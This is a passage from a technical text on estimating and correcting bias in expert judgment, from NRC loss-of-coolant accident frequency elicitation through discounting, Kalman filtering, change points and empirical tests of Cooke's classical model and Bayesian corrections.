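A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) begins when a break lets cooling water escape from the reactor. US rules require plants to withstand a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. The NRC considered basing the rule on how often breaks of different sizes occur, but large pipes almost never break. It therefore asked a panel of experts to estimate the frequencies, as described in the NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008).

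The organizers first ran a pilot and trained the panelists. Four analysts worked out reference cases for pipes, some from operating experience and others from models of how cracks grow. Each panelist then individually answered questions about the causes of breaks and gave uncertainties for the answers. The NRC used these answers to calculate a frequency distribution for six sizes of break and three periods, up to 60 years of plant operation, for the two main types of US reactor. The panelists broadly agreed about the important causes but differed much more about the numbers.

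The NRC varied several choices in its analysis, including the shape of the distributions, the correlations and an adjustment for overconfident panelists. The method of combining the panelists' estimates had the largest effect. An invented example shows why. Five experts give medians of 1 × 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵ breaks per reactor-year, each with an error factor of 10.

| How the analyst combines them | Mean | 95th percentile |
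|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the five figures | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Arithmetic mean of the five figures | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Equal-weight mixture of the five distributions | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The highest of the five experts' estimates accounts for about 70% of the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean weights the logarithms of all five equally. In this example, adjusting for overconfidence can matter as much as the choice of mean. Raising every expert's error factor from 10 to 30 leaves the medians unchanged but triples the means. The NRC also published estimates with corrected error factors.

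In the real study, geometric means were close to the panelists' medians and generally agreed with operating experience and earlier estimates, except where the panel expected aging materials to cause more breaks. Combining the estimates with arithmetic means or mixtures gave significantly higher means and 95th percentiles. The NRC declined to recommend one set of frequencies for every use, and its staff considered the full range of sensitivity results when choosing a break size for the proposed rule.

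Operating experience is a useful check on estimates for small breaks, which are more common, but a very weak one for large breaks. In the invented example, the geometric mean predicts an average of 0.04 large breaks in 15,000 reactor-years, and the arithmetic mean predicts 0.12. The chance of seeing none is 96% under the first and 89% under the second, so a record with no large breaks hardly favors either method.

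Even for small breaks, the estimated frequency depends heavily on the prior when no events have been observed. An exercise in Kelly and Smith's course assumes no small loss-of-coolant accidents (LOCAs) in 2,276 reactor-years. The exercise's gamma prior, with shape 0.1 and rate 100 reactor-years, gives a posterior mean of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The standard noninformative prior from the same course gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, about five times as high. An expert's estimate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ would therefore look too high under the first prior and too low under the second.

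### Separating bias from everything else

An error ratio calculated from later data contains more than the expert's error. On the log scale,

observed ln E = b + ε + g + h + e

where b and ε are the expert's bias and case-by-case error, as before. The term g is the log of the true rate when the expert made the estimate divided by the true rate when the plants collected the data. It is positive if the equipment improved. The term h is the difference between the expert's definition of a failure and the one in the data, and e is the sampling error of the count (variance about 1/k, as before).

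For diesel failures to start, the observed ln E is 2.1. If the true rate in 1972 was 2.2%, improvement accounts for 1.5 of this, and the study's estimate was too high for its time by a factor of 1.8. If the rate was 5.4%, improvement accounts for 2.4, and the estimate was slightly too low. The experts look pessimistic or optimistic depending on whether a spurious trip counts as a failure to start.

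An analyst can allow for this by treating the improvement as uncertain. Suppose he gives b a standard normal prior, sets σ to 0.9, and is 90% confident that diesels improved by a factor of 2 to 10. The best estimate of b is then 0.29, so he would divide the source's next estimate by 1.3, instead of the 3.2 he would use if he ignored the improvement. For a safety system, dividing by too much is the dangerous mistake because it makes the equipment look more reliable than it is.

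Data from the first few years after 1975 would provide a better test, because the plants would have changed little and the results would not have been available when the study was written. The 1972 data are close enough in time, but they were used to help set the ranges. The later averages avoid that problem but cover different machines.

For core melts, the same adjustment works in the other direction. Three accidents in 12,500 reactor-years give an E of 0.375 for the study's mean. With the same prior and dispersion, and a sampling variance of 1/3, the best estimate of b is −0.46, which would multiply the next core-melt frequency from a similar study by 1.6. If reactors became safer after 1975, the plants that the study described were more likely to melt than the average plant in the record, and the study underestimated their core-melt frequency by more than this E indicates. If they were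 twice as likely to melt as the average plant, the factor would be 2.2.

However, the world's reactors include designs and operators that the American study did not cover. These may have been more dangerous than the plants in the study, in which case a factor of 1.6 is already too large. Three accidents are too few to measure either effect from the counts alone.

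## Bias that changes over time and the weight of old forecasts

In the nuclear comparison, analysts had to allow for diesel generators that improved after the experts judged them. Experts change too, and an average over their whole record may describe a bias they no longer have. Analysts can give recent errors more weight, but this leaves them less evidence for estimating the bias.

### Why bias drifts

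An expert who sees how his estimates turned out may learn from them. Suppose an expert estimates the failure rate of one new component in each of four rounds, and each component runs long enough for him to learn its true rate before the next round. His log errors are −1.2, −0.9, −0.4 and −0.1, oldest first. His first estimate was less than a third of the true rate, and his latest was about 10% too low.

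A panel's average bias can change even if no member's bias does. If half the members have a bias of −1.2 and the other half have none, the average is −0.6. If the biased half retires and unbiased experts replace them, the average becomes zero in a single round.

An expert's bias can also change when the quantity he forecasts starts growing faster and his method stays the same. If he always predicts that the quantity will double in a year, his log error is zero when it doubles, −0.41 when it triples and −0.69 when it quadruples.

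### Discounting old errors

The simplest treatment multiplies the weight of every past error by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, each time a new round arrives. An error that is a rounds old then has weight δ^a, and the estimated bias is the weighted average

b̂ = Σ δ^(aᵢ)eᵢ / Σ δ^(aᵢ)

For the expert above, equal weights give a bias of −0.65 and a correction factor of 1.9. With a half-life of one round, δ is 0.5 and the weights are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The weighted sum is −0.675 and the weights add up to 1.875, so the bias is −0.36 and the factor is 1.4.

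With one outcome per round, the total weight is 1 + δ + δ² + …, which never exceeds 1/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.5, a record of any length carries no more weight than two undiscounted outcomes. An analyst who discounts old outcomes therefore can't become as certain about b as a long record would otherwise allow.

If the analyst also has a normal prior for the bias, each round updates its mean b̂ and variance v as follows:

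1/vₜ = δ/vₜ₋₁ + 1/σ²

b̂ₜ = vₜ(δb̂ₜ₋₁/vₜ₋₁ + eₜ/σ²)

With δ = 1, these are the formulas for a constant bias. With a smaller δ, the analyst divides the old variance by δ before using the new error.

### A bias that follows a random walk

Discounting can look like an arbitrary rule, but it follows from a model in which the bias takes a random step each round:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + ωₜ, where ωₜ is normal with mean 0 and variance W

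eₜ = bₜ + εₜ, where εₜ is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²

The Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, computes the posterior for the current bias one round at a time. *The Kalman Filter*, part of an online textbook, gives the one-dimensional version. Applied to the bias, its steps are

R = vₜ₋₁ + W

K = R/(R + σ²)

b̂ₜ = b̂ₜ₋₁ + K(eₜ − b̂ₜ₋₁)

vₜ = (1 − K)R

R is the variance of the bias before the new error arrives. The estimate then moves toward the new error by a fraction K, called the gain, of the gap between them.

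After many rounds, v and K settle at constant values. Substituting the third line into itself repeatedly then gives

b̂ₜ = K[eₜ + (1 − K)eₜ₋₁ + (1 − K)²eₜ₋₂ + …]

This is the discounted average with δ = 1 − K. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* describes how the economist Milton Friedman used the same weights in 1956 to model consumers' forecasts of their income, but justified them only informally. John Muth later asked what kind of process would make such a forecast optimal. One answer is a random walk observed with noise.

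The last two steps of the filter also give v = Kσ², so in the steady state R = v/δ. Adding W to the variance each round is then the same as dividing it by δ, and the two are related by

W = σ²(1 − δ)²/δ

The analyst can use this to check whether a discount factor is believable. The table assumes a σ of 0.9.

| δ | Half-life in rounds | Maximum weight, in outcomes | Standard deviation of the bias's step per round |
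|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 0.01 |

An analyst who chooses a half-life of one round assumes that the expert's bias typically changes by a factor of 1.9 between rounds. That may be true of someone who has just received feedback for the first time, but it is unlikely to be true of an engineer with thirty years' experience.

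The random walk is equally likely to move up or down, so the filter always lags behind a steady trend. A straight line fitted to the four errors rises by 0.38 per round and predicts a log error of +0.30 next time. An analyst who used that line would divide the expert's estimate by 1.3 instead of multiplying it by 1.4. But with a σ of 0.9, the standard error of the extrapolated bias is 1.1, and an expert who is learning has no reason to keep moving in the same direction once his bias reaches zero. The filter's lag therefore seems a smaller risk here than extrapolating the trend.

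### Change points

A random walk is a poor description of a panel that replaces half its members at once. The alternative is a bias that stays constant until some round c and then takes a new value. If the analyst gives the old and new values the same prior, the probability of a change after round c is

P(c | e₁, …, eₙ) ∝ P(c) · m(e₁, …, e_c) · m(e_{c+1}, …, eₙ)

where m is the probability density of a run of errors that share one unknown bias, averaged over the prior for that bias. For no change, the last two factors become a single m for the whole record.

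In the example, each bias has a standard normal prior and σ is 0.9. The analyst gives a 50% probability to no change and divides the rest equally among the three possible dates of a change. The four errors raise the probability of no change only to 56%. Averaging over all four possibilities gives a correction factor of 1.5. If σ were 0.3, the same errors would raise the probability of a change to 80%, and the most likely date would be after the second round.

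The analyst often already knows the date from a membership list or a change in the elicitation method. Adding a large variance to v at that date is then enough for the filter to re-estimate the bias.

A single average over a long period can be misleading, as forecasts of US inflation show. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* summarizes a 2025 working paper by Frydman and Tabor on the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1970 to 2021. Earlier research had found that when forecasters raised their forecasts, inflation tended to exceed even the new forecasts, as if they had revised too little. Frydman and Tabor estimated that in the 1970s, inflation exceeded the forecast by a further 1.12 points for each point of upward revision (standard error 0.60). From 1980 to 2019, the figure was 0.07 (standard error 0.14).

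An algorithm that searched for the dates of the breaks found several, both in the average error and in the relationship between errors and revisions. That relationship was significantly positive only from 1972 to early 1974. An economist who learned to correct for it in the 1970s and kept doing so would have made forecasts worse for the next four decades.

### Choosing the discount factor

The analyst can compare discount factors by how well each would have predicted the next error from the earlier ones. The score is

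S(δ) = Σ ln N(eₜ; b̂ₜ₋₁, vₜ₋₁/δ + σ²)

where N is the normal density with the given mean and variance. The table uses the four errors, a standard normal prior for the bias and a σ of 0.9. The first round is left out because δ does not affect it. The last column assumes that the analyst knows nothing else about the quantity.

| δ | Score, rounds 2 to 4 | Correction factor | 90% interval for a new estimate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
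|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.16 | 1.7 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.8 | −3.28 | 1.6 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | −3.66 | 1.4 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

The constant-bias model scores better than the model with a half-life of one round (δ = 0.5), but only by 1.6 to 1. The errors shrink every time, but with a σ of 0.9 such a run could easily be chance, and the discounted model is penalized for predicting a wider spread than the errors show. If σ is 0.3, the discounted model scores better by 3.6 to 1. The result therefore depends on σ, which four outcomes cannot determine either.

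Telling nearby values of δ apart takes a long record. If the analyst knows σ, it takes about 70 rounds on average to favor a true δ of 0.8 over 0.9 by 10 to 1, and about 150 to favor a true δ of 0.9 over 0.8 by the same margin. With a short record, the analyst can average the results over several values of δ, weighting each value by its score, or estimate a single δ from many experts' records together.

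Heavier discounting lowers the correction factor from 1.7 to 1.4 but raises the upper end of the interval from 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻³, because the analyst is less certain of the current bias. An analyst who reduced the correction but kept the interval at its old width would miss this increase.

### Sparse forecasts from a changing crowd

A forecast can also go out of date before its question is resolved. If an expert gave an event a 30% chance two months ago and has not updated it since, the analyst has to decide how much weight that figure still deserves. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) modeled this problem in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, using data from 2,365 forecasters and 166 questions about world events between September 2011 and May 2013. Forecasters could update as often as they liked, but the median number of forecasts per person per question was one, so the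 group making forecasts was largely different each day.

The forecasters rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5. In the model, the log-odds stated by a forecaster in group j on day t are

logit(pₜ) = bⱼXₜ + noise, with Xₜ = γXₜ₋₁ + wₜ

Xₜ is the log-odds that the crowd's combined information supports, and wₜ is the random effect of each day's news. A Kalman filter estimates Xₜ even on days with few or no forecasts. The multiplier bⱼ (not the bias b above) is below 1 if the group's probabilities are too close to 50%.

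As with any shared bias, it is impossible to tell from the forecasts alone how underconfident the whole crowd is. Satopää and colleagues first set one group's multiplier to 1, then rescaled all the multipliers by the common factor that gave the best scores on settled questions. They fitted the model to nine-tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested it on every question.

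| Method | Average Brier score per question |
|---|---|
| Discounted average of the probabilities | 0.102 |
| Discounted average, with a beta-distribution correction | 0.091 |
| Discounted average of corrected log-odds | 0.090 |
| Moving crowd belief, no bias correction | 0.089 |
| Moving crowd belief, with group multipliers | 0.082 |

The full model did best, but its lead is small. Scores varied between questions with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so each average has a standard error of about 0.011. Comparing methods on the same questions is more precise than this standard error suggests, but with 166 questions, a difference of 0.007 is still somewhat uncertain.

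All five groups were underconfident, and the groups that claimed more expertise were less underconfident. Satopää and colleagues give the usual explanation for underconfidence in averaged forecasts, which is that partly informed people give probabilities near 50%. They note that individuals could still be overconfident.

Only the crowd's belief changes over time in this model; the multipliers stay fixed, although the forecasters could see a leaderboard of the best scores and may have learned from it. The model also has no term for a general tendency to say yes or no. Satopää and colleagues reversed the wording of some questions so that exactly half of the events "happened", which would partly hide such a tendency. In a risk model, where the main worry may be that experts give every accident too low a probability, the analyst would have to add that term and let it change over time.

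### Economic forecasts with drifting corrections

McAlinn and West (2016), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, let the corrections themselves change. Their method treats the outcome as a regression on the forecasts:

yₜ = θₜ₀ + θₜ₁xₜ₁ + … + θₜⱼxₜⱼ + νₜ

Each xₜⱼ is an unknown value drawn from forecaster j's stated distribution, so a forecaster who states a wide distribution contributes less precise information. The intercept θₜ₀ absorbs bias that the forecasters share, and the other coefficients correct and weight them individually. All the coefficients follow random walks governed by a discount factor, and a second discount factor lets the residual variance change. Because the regression has an intercept and its weights need not add up to one, it can predict a value below every forecast when all the forecasters are too high, which a weighted average cannot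 do.

McAlinn and West tested the method on quarterly US inflation from 1990 to 2014, after fitting it to earlier data. The four forecasters were simple statistical models, not people.

| Method | Mean squared error, one quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0598 | 0.416 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.0575 | 0.428 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.0617 | 0.488 |
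| Dynamic synthesis, fitted to one-quarter forecasts | 0.0512 | 0.400 |
| Dynamic synthesis, fitted to four-quarter forecasts | | 0.369 |

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its probability given all past data, without discounting older data. By 1990 it had put nearly all its weight on one model. The dynamic method relied mostly on a different model after 1990 and sharply reduced the first model's weight during the 2008 financial crisis.

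The comparison somewhat favors the new method. McAlinn and West chose discount factors that gave good accuracy, although they report that nearby values led to the same conclusions. They also used revised inflation figures, which forecasters at the time did not have.

They recommend discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99, adjusted on a training period. The analyst should raise the factor if the coefficients change sharply and lower it if they barely move. Values that are too low can help slightly in the short term but perform poorly at longer horizons. For one-quarter forecasts they discounted the coefficients by 0.95, which gives a maximum weight of 20 quarters. For four-quarter forecasts, which contained less signal, they used 0.99. This advice suits a series with a hundred outcomes, but for the expert with four outcomes, a δ of 0.9 gives a correction factor of 1.8, almost the same as equal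 weights would give. *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula* (2024) lists later applications of the method to monetary policy and COVID-19 hospitalizations, which also produce frequent outcomes.

### Experts who have already corrected themselves

Discounting old forecasts adapts to a change in bias only after new outcomes arrive. Suppose an expert's bias has long been −0.7, meaning his estimates are typically half the true value. If he learns this and doubles his next estimate, an analyst working from the same record will double it again, and the result will be twice the true value.

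If the expert's bias has fallen to zero permanently, the analyst's estimate of it after k new outcomes is about −0.7δᵏ. After three outcomes, the analyst is still multiplying by 1.4 if δ is 0.8, but only by 1.1 if δ is 0.5.

It is better to ask the expert what figure he would have given before seeing his record, and apply the old correction to that. If he cannot separate that figure from his current one, the analyst can assign a probability to his having already corrected himself. At even odds, the average bias is −0.35, the correction factor is 1.4, and the uncertainty about the bias gains a component with a standard deviation of 0.35. The record should also state which estimates the expert made after receiving feedback, since the date of the feedback is a natural change point for his bias.

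Correcting experts who have no bias left makes their forecasts less accurate, even if the analyst's estimate of the bias is right on average. The estimate is then a discounted average of pure noise, with a variance of σ²(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), and the correction adds this variance to the squared log error. The error rises by 5% when the discount factor δ is 0.9 and by 33% when it is 0.5.

Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, corrected professional macroeconomic forecasts for biases that economists had reported in surveys of such forecasts, using only the data available at each date. For most of these biases, the corrections would have made the errors larger. Using only a moving window of recent data did little to help. Eva and Winkler think the most likely reason is that the biases were unstable. When a bias drifts, old errors contain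 less information about the next one, however the analyst weights them.

They estimated their corrections by least squares, with no prior to pull small or doubtful biases toward zero, so a Bayesian correction might have done less damage. They found an exception in interest rate forecasts, whose average bias was stable enough for a correction to help.

### Questions that take years to settle

A ten-year forecast made in 2016 can't be scored until 2026, but its error reflects the expert's bias in 2016. The analyst should therefore discount errors by the date of the forecast, not the date of the outcome. Discounting by outcome date would give this error more weight than the error of a one-year forecast made in 2024, even though the 2024 forecast is eight years more recent.

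The lag also adds uncertainty, because the bias can have changed in the ten years since the last forecast with a known outcome. Under the random walk, the variance of today's bias is v + LW, where L is the number of rounds since that forecast. With yearly rounds, a σ of 0.9 and a δ of 0.8, v is 0.162 and W is 0.0405, so the standard deviation is 0.75 after ten years, compared with 0.45 if the outcomes of last year's forecasts were already known.

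Discounting and the random walk disagree here because they match only when an outcome arrives every round. Dividing v by δ ten times would give a standard deviation of 1.23, which is much too wide if the bias follows the random walk. The analyst should use the random-walk formula for gaps in the record.

Forecasts on questions that take years to resolve also overlap. If an expert makes a ten-year forecast every year, consecutive forecasts share nine of their ten years, so one surprise can cause errors in several in a row. Ten such errors contain far less information than ten independent ones. Eva and Winkler allow for such overlap in their significance tests, although their forecasts reach only a few quarters ahead.

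Short-range questions supply newer evidence, but their bias may differ from that of long-range forecasts. McAlinn and West fitted a separate model for each horizon. Their four-quarter model, which paired each outcome with the forecasts made four quarters earlier, had quite different coefficients from the one-quarter model. When they instead extended the one-quarter model to four quarters, it greatly understated the uncertainty. The equal-weight average of the forecasts assigned about 2.3 times as much probability density to the actual inflation figures as the extended model did.

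Before an outcome is known, an expert's revisions give some information about the error in his old estimates. The log error of an old estimate is the log ratio of the old estimate to the new one, plus the log error of the new one. If an expert raises a failure rate from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, the revision implies a log error of −1.1 in the old estimate, provided that the new one is right on average. If he still estimates too low, the old error was larger than this.

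## Testing whether the correction improves estimates

Eva and Winkler's corrections would have made many economic forecasts worse, even though each addressed a bias that economists had reported. An analyst should therefore test a correction on estimates that were not used to fit it.

### Setting up the test

The analyst sets aside some of the cases, estimates the bias and dispersion from the rest, and corrects the estimates in the cases set aside. With a short record, the analyst can repeat this with different cases until every case has been set aside. All estimates of the same quantity have to be set aside together, because a correction fitted to some of them would already reflect the outcome. If the bias may have changed over time, it is better to fit the correction to earlier cases and test it on later ones.

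The median absolute log error measures the typical size of a miss in either direction. Interval coverage is the share of 90% intervals that contain the true value. The log score is the average log density at the true value. It falls if a distribution is in the wrong place or is too wide or too narrow.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an expert's first five outcomes gave a bias of −0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.97 for a corrected estimate. He then estimates five more valves, each with an error factor of 3, and his log errors are −1.8, −0.9, −0.5, 0.1 and −1.2. The geometric mean of a panel's estimates for the same valves, with the same error factor, has log errors of −1.3, −0.7, −0.4, −0.2 and −0.9.

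| Method | Median absolute log error | 90% intervals containing the truth | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's own distributions | 0.9 | 3 of 5 | −1.80 |
| Same medians, wider intervals | 0.9 | 4 of 5 | −1.50 |
| Full correction | 0.6 | 5 of 5 | −1.14 |
| Panel's simple average | 0.7 | 4 of 5 | −1.23 |

The second row separates the two parts of the correction. Widening the intervals provides nearly half of the gain in log score, and shifting the medians provides the rest. The total gain of 0.66 has a standard error of 0.54, so five cases are too few to show that the correction works. The simple average does almost as well without using any record, so the test should include it.

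A test needs many more outcomes when each is only a yes or no. Researchers compared the judgments of optimistic and pessimistic experts about the Nereid-UI, a robotic vehicle for exploring under sea ice, with the outcomes of 16 later missions. As an invented example, suppose the optimists put the chance of losing the vehicle at 2% per mission and the pessimists at 20%. Sixteen missions without a loss would favor the optimists by 26 to 1, but by only 1.6 to 1 if the pessimists had said 5%.

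### Shirazi's test on 1,922 estimates

Shirazi, whose dissertation Mosleh supervised, ran one of the largest tests of Bayesian corrections. The estimates came from 28 case studies on subjects such as hotel occupancy, hog prices, heart murmurs and population growth, and included forecasts from statistical models that experts had built or reviewed. The error ratios had a mean of 1.2 and a median of 1.0, and about 5% of them were above 3.

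A case-specific correction, which learns from other errors in the same case study, moved an average of 77% of estimates closer to the truth. This is the unweighted average of 28 percentages, which ranged from 57% to 100%, so the TU Delft data, at 63%, count only once despite including many panels. Most of the other percentages are multiples of one-seventh, such as 57%, 71% and 86%, which suggests that a typical case had only about seven test estimates.

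Some of these tests also used information that no analyst would have. In one example, five experts estimate a quantity whose true value is 0.027. To correct the second expert's estimate, Shirazi uses the first expert's error ratio of 0.704, which nobody could calculate without knowing the true value. Even with this information, the model moved the second expert's estimate from 0.05 to 0.06, further from the truth. With all five experts included, it gave 0.039 when they were added in one order and 0.069 in another, although the last expert was the same in both. Bayes' theorem should give the same answer in either order. The second calculation swaps two of the error ratios, so the difference probably comes from a mistake in the example.

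Counting improved estimates also ignores the size of the changes. In the benzene data, the correction improved 13 of 21 estimates. It moved one estimate from 21.7 to 7.9 and another from 8.6 to 6.5, when the true value for both was 7.5. Both count as improvements, though the second went from 15% too high to 13% too low and got slightly worse on the log scale. The drop in median absolute log error across all 21 estimates, from 0.25 to 0.15, is more informative than the count. But here too, the correction seems to have used errors that depended on the true values being estimated.

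The dissertation's figures for the generic correction are inconsistent. With the posterior mean, 50% of estimates improved according to one chapter and 57% according to another. With the posterior median, 52% improved. The correction also changes, from a median error ratio of 1.27 and a dispersion of 0.46 in one chapter to 1.2 and 0.69 in the next.

This test replaced each expert's estimate with the geometric mean of the other experts' estimates, divided by 1.27. It did not compare the result with the undivided mean. The table shows both values for the five experts in the example above.

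| Expert's own estimate | Error ratio | Others' geometric mean: error ratio | Same, after dividing by 1.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.019 | 0.70 | 1.07 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 1.85 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 0.02 | 0.74 | 1.06 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.74 | 1.06 | 0.83 |
| 0.035 | 1.30 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Shirazi counts all five as improved by the correction. But in every row, the plain average of the other experts is closer to the truth than the corrected average, so the improvement came from averaging, and the correction made it smaller.

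The dissertation also tested how many experts a panel needs, and concluded that three are enough if improving 50–60% of estimates is satisfactory. With case-specific corrections, 53% of estimates improved with two experts, 62% with three, 75% with seven and 70% with ten. The gain beyond three experts is uneven but not obviously negligible. For the generic correction, the reported percentages do not match the counts beside them. The reported averages are 53% for the posterior mean and 50% for the median, but the counts give 51% and 62%.

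### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's method for using seed questions, which he calls the classical model, weights experts by their performance but does not shift their answers. The true value should fall below an expert's 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th percentile and the median 45% of the time, between the median and the 95th percentile 45% of the time, and above the 95th percentile 5% of the time. If sᵢ are the observed shares for N questions and pᵢ the expected ones, the test statistic is

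2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

For a calibrated expert, this statistic has approximately a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert's statistical accuracy (formerly called the calibration score) is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a value at least as large as theirs. The table gives the statistical accuracy of three invented experts who each answered ten questions.

| Expert | Truth below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Statistical accuracy |
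|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Always too low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |

An information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a uniform or log-uniform background. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the statistical accuracy and information scores, and the combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Statistical accuracy can vary by many powers of ten, so it usually dominates the product. Hartley and French note that most experts often get zero weight, and that in many cases one expert gets all the weight.

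The third expert in the table could be Expert A, whose estimates only need multiplying by four, but the classical model gives him almost no weight. Hartley and French object to this because adjusting for a consistent bias would let the analyst use the expert's full judgment. If every expert on a panel estimates too low by a similar factor, no choice of weights can remove the shared bias.

### How performance weights do on new questions

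Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, tested the classical model on the 49 TU Delft studies since 2006. They calculated the weights from about 80% of a study's seed questions and scored the combined distributions on the rest. For a study with ten questions, they averaged the scores over all 45 ways to choose eight for calculating the weights.

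Performance weights had a higher combined score (statistical accuracy times information) than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about 2 in 10 million by the binomial formula, though the paper prints a smaller probability. The typical ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score was 1.63. It was 2.1 in studies whose best expert had a statistical accuracy above 50%, and 1.2 in the others, so the method depends on having at least one good expert.

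The advantage of performance weights came from narrower distributions. Average statistical accuracy on the new questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. An analyst who worries mainly that the true value will fall outside the stated range might therefore prefer equal weights. The test also uses the same kind of score that determines the performance weights, which may favor them.

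The weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 splits. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to one depending on which questions the split used. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such a test supports the weighting method in general but not the particular weights in a study.

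They also compared point predictions. The medians of the performance-weighted distributions were, in their words, 58% closer to the truth than an equal-weight average of the experts' medians. That means the average's typical error was 1.58 times as large, so performance weighting reduced the error by 37%. However, an arithmetic average of medians is a weak baseline when experts differ by powers of ten. Using the median of the equal-weight combined distribution instead reduces the error by 22%, and performance weighting improves on that by only about 18%.

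### The random expert hypothesis

Weighting experts by performance makes sense only if some are consistently better than others. The random expert hypothesis holds that differences in experts' scores are due to chance, such as a bad day or an unlucky choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this hypothesis with their 1,000 shuffled panels for each study.

In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels' averages. Chance would produce two or three such studies. In another test, the real panels' positions among the shuffled ones, each measured from 0 to 1, added up to 38.4. The total expected by chance was 24.5, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The hypothesis is almost certainly false for these studies as a group, though it may hold for some of them. Cooke and colleagues calculate that rejecting it for all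 49 would be a mistake in about 11 cases.

They argue that this also refutes equal weighting, because equal weights assume that experts do not differ. But an analyst may be sure that experts differ and still use equal weights, because ten seed questions are too few to tell who is better. The result is better evidence for estimating each expert's own errors, with partial pooling to allow for the short record.

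### Bayesian corrections against performance weights

Hartley (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement*, tested the Bayesian model he developed with French. In this test, the model corrected only the width of each expert's intervals and did not change the median, so the results do not show whether correcting bias helps.

Hartley first applied the correction to individual experts in 24 TU Delft studies, giving 189 expert records. On questions left out of the fitting, statistical accuracy improved for 92% of the experts. The information score improved for only 1.6%, because most intervals became wider, and the combined score improved for 60%. The correction helped more in large panels. In each of the four studies with more than ten experts, the combined score improved for over 70% of the experts. Hartley suggests this is because the model learns about each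 expert from the others, but four studies are weak evidence for that.

He then compared the full model, which also combines the experts, with performance weights in 28 studies.

| Measure | Bayesian model did better in |
|---|---|
| Average statistical accuracy | 20 of 28 studies |
| Average information | 2 of 28 studies |
| Combined score | 912 of 2,706 sets of left-out questions |

The Bayesian model did worse in about two-thirds of the comparisons on the combined score. Hartley cautions that this score has the same motivation as performance weighting, and he calls for measures that favor neither method. He also reports equal weights for three of the studies.

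| Average statistical accuracy | Icelandic eruption | Lake Erie carp | Ice sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Performance weights | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Equal weights | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Equal weights had the best statistical accuracy in two of the three but the lowest information score in all three. The Bayesian model gives narrower distributions than equal weights because it estimates a consensus among the experts, and this narrowing partly offsets the widening.

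The choice of method mattered less for the medians. Across 548 quantities of interest in 20 studies, the Bayesian and performance-weighted medians had a correlation of 0.82, or 0.99 without a few outliers. Some of the outliers came from the Lake Erie study, where performance weighting relied on one expert whose estimates were many powers of ten lower than those of some other experts. The Bayesian model also failed to converge properly in a fire study with four experts and seven seed questions, where each fit used only five questions.

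Wilson, Farrow and colleagues' reconciliation model did slightly better than performance weights, but on the log score instead of the combined score. The two Bayesian models also differ, so the choice of score may not fully explain the difference in results. For a risk model, the log score seems better because it directly penalizes giving too little probability to what happened.

### Fat-tailed errors

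Cooke's average relative error does not converge, which is a sign of fat tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than a normal or lognormal distribution would predict. The table compares a lognormal with a dispersion of 0.9 to a power-law tail that gives the same probability to errors above a factor of ten. Beyond that point, errors ten times larger are only ten times rarer under the power law, and its mean is infinite.

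| Estimate too high by more than a factor of | Lognormal | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 190 |
| 100 | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10¹⁴ | 1 in 19,000 |

Relative error can show fat tails only among overestimates, because a positive estimate that is too low cannot miss by more than 100% of the true value. Underestimates are usually the greater danger in a risk model, and they can be extreme too. Shirazi's error ratios range from 0.0003, which is more than 3,000 times too low, to 21.3. If the ratios were lognormal with a median of 1 and 5% of them above 3, a ratio above 21 would occur about twice in a million estimates, and one as low as 0.0003 practically never.

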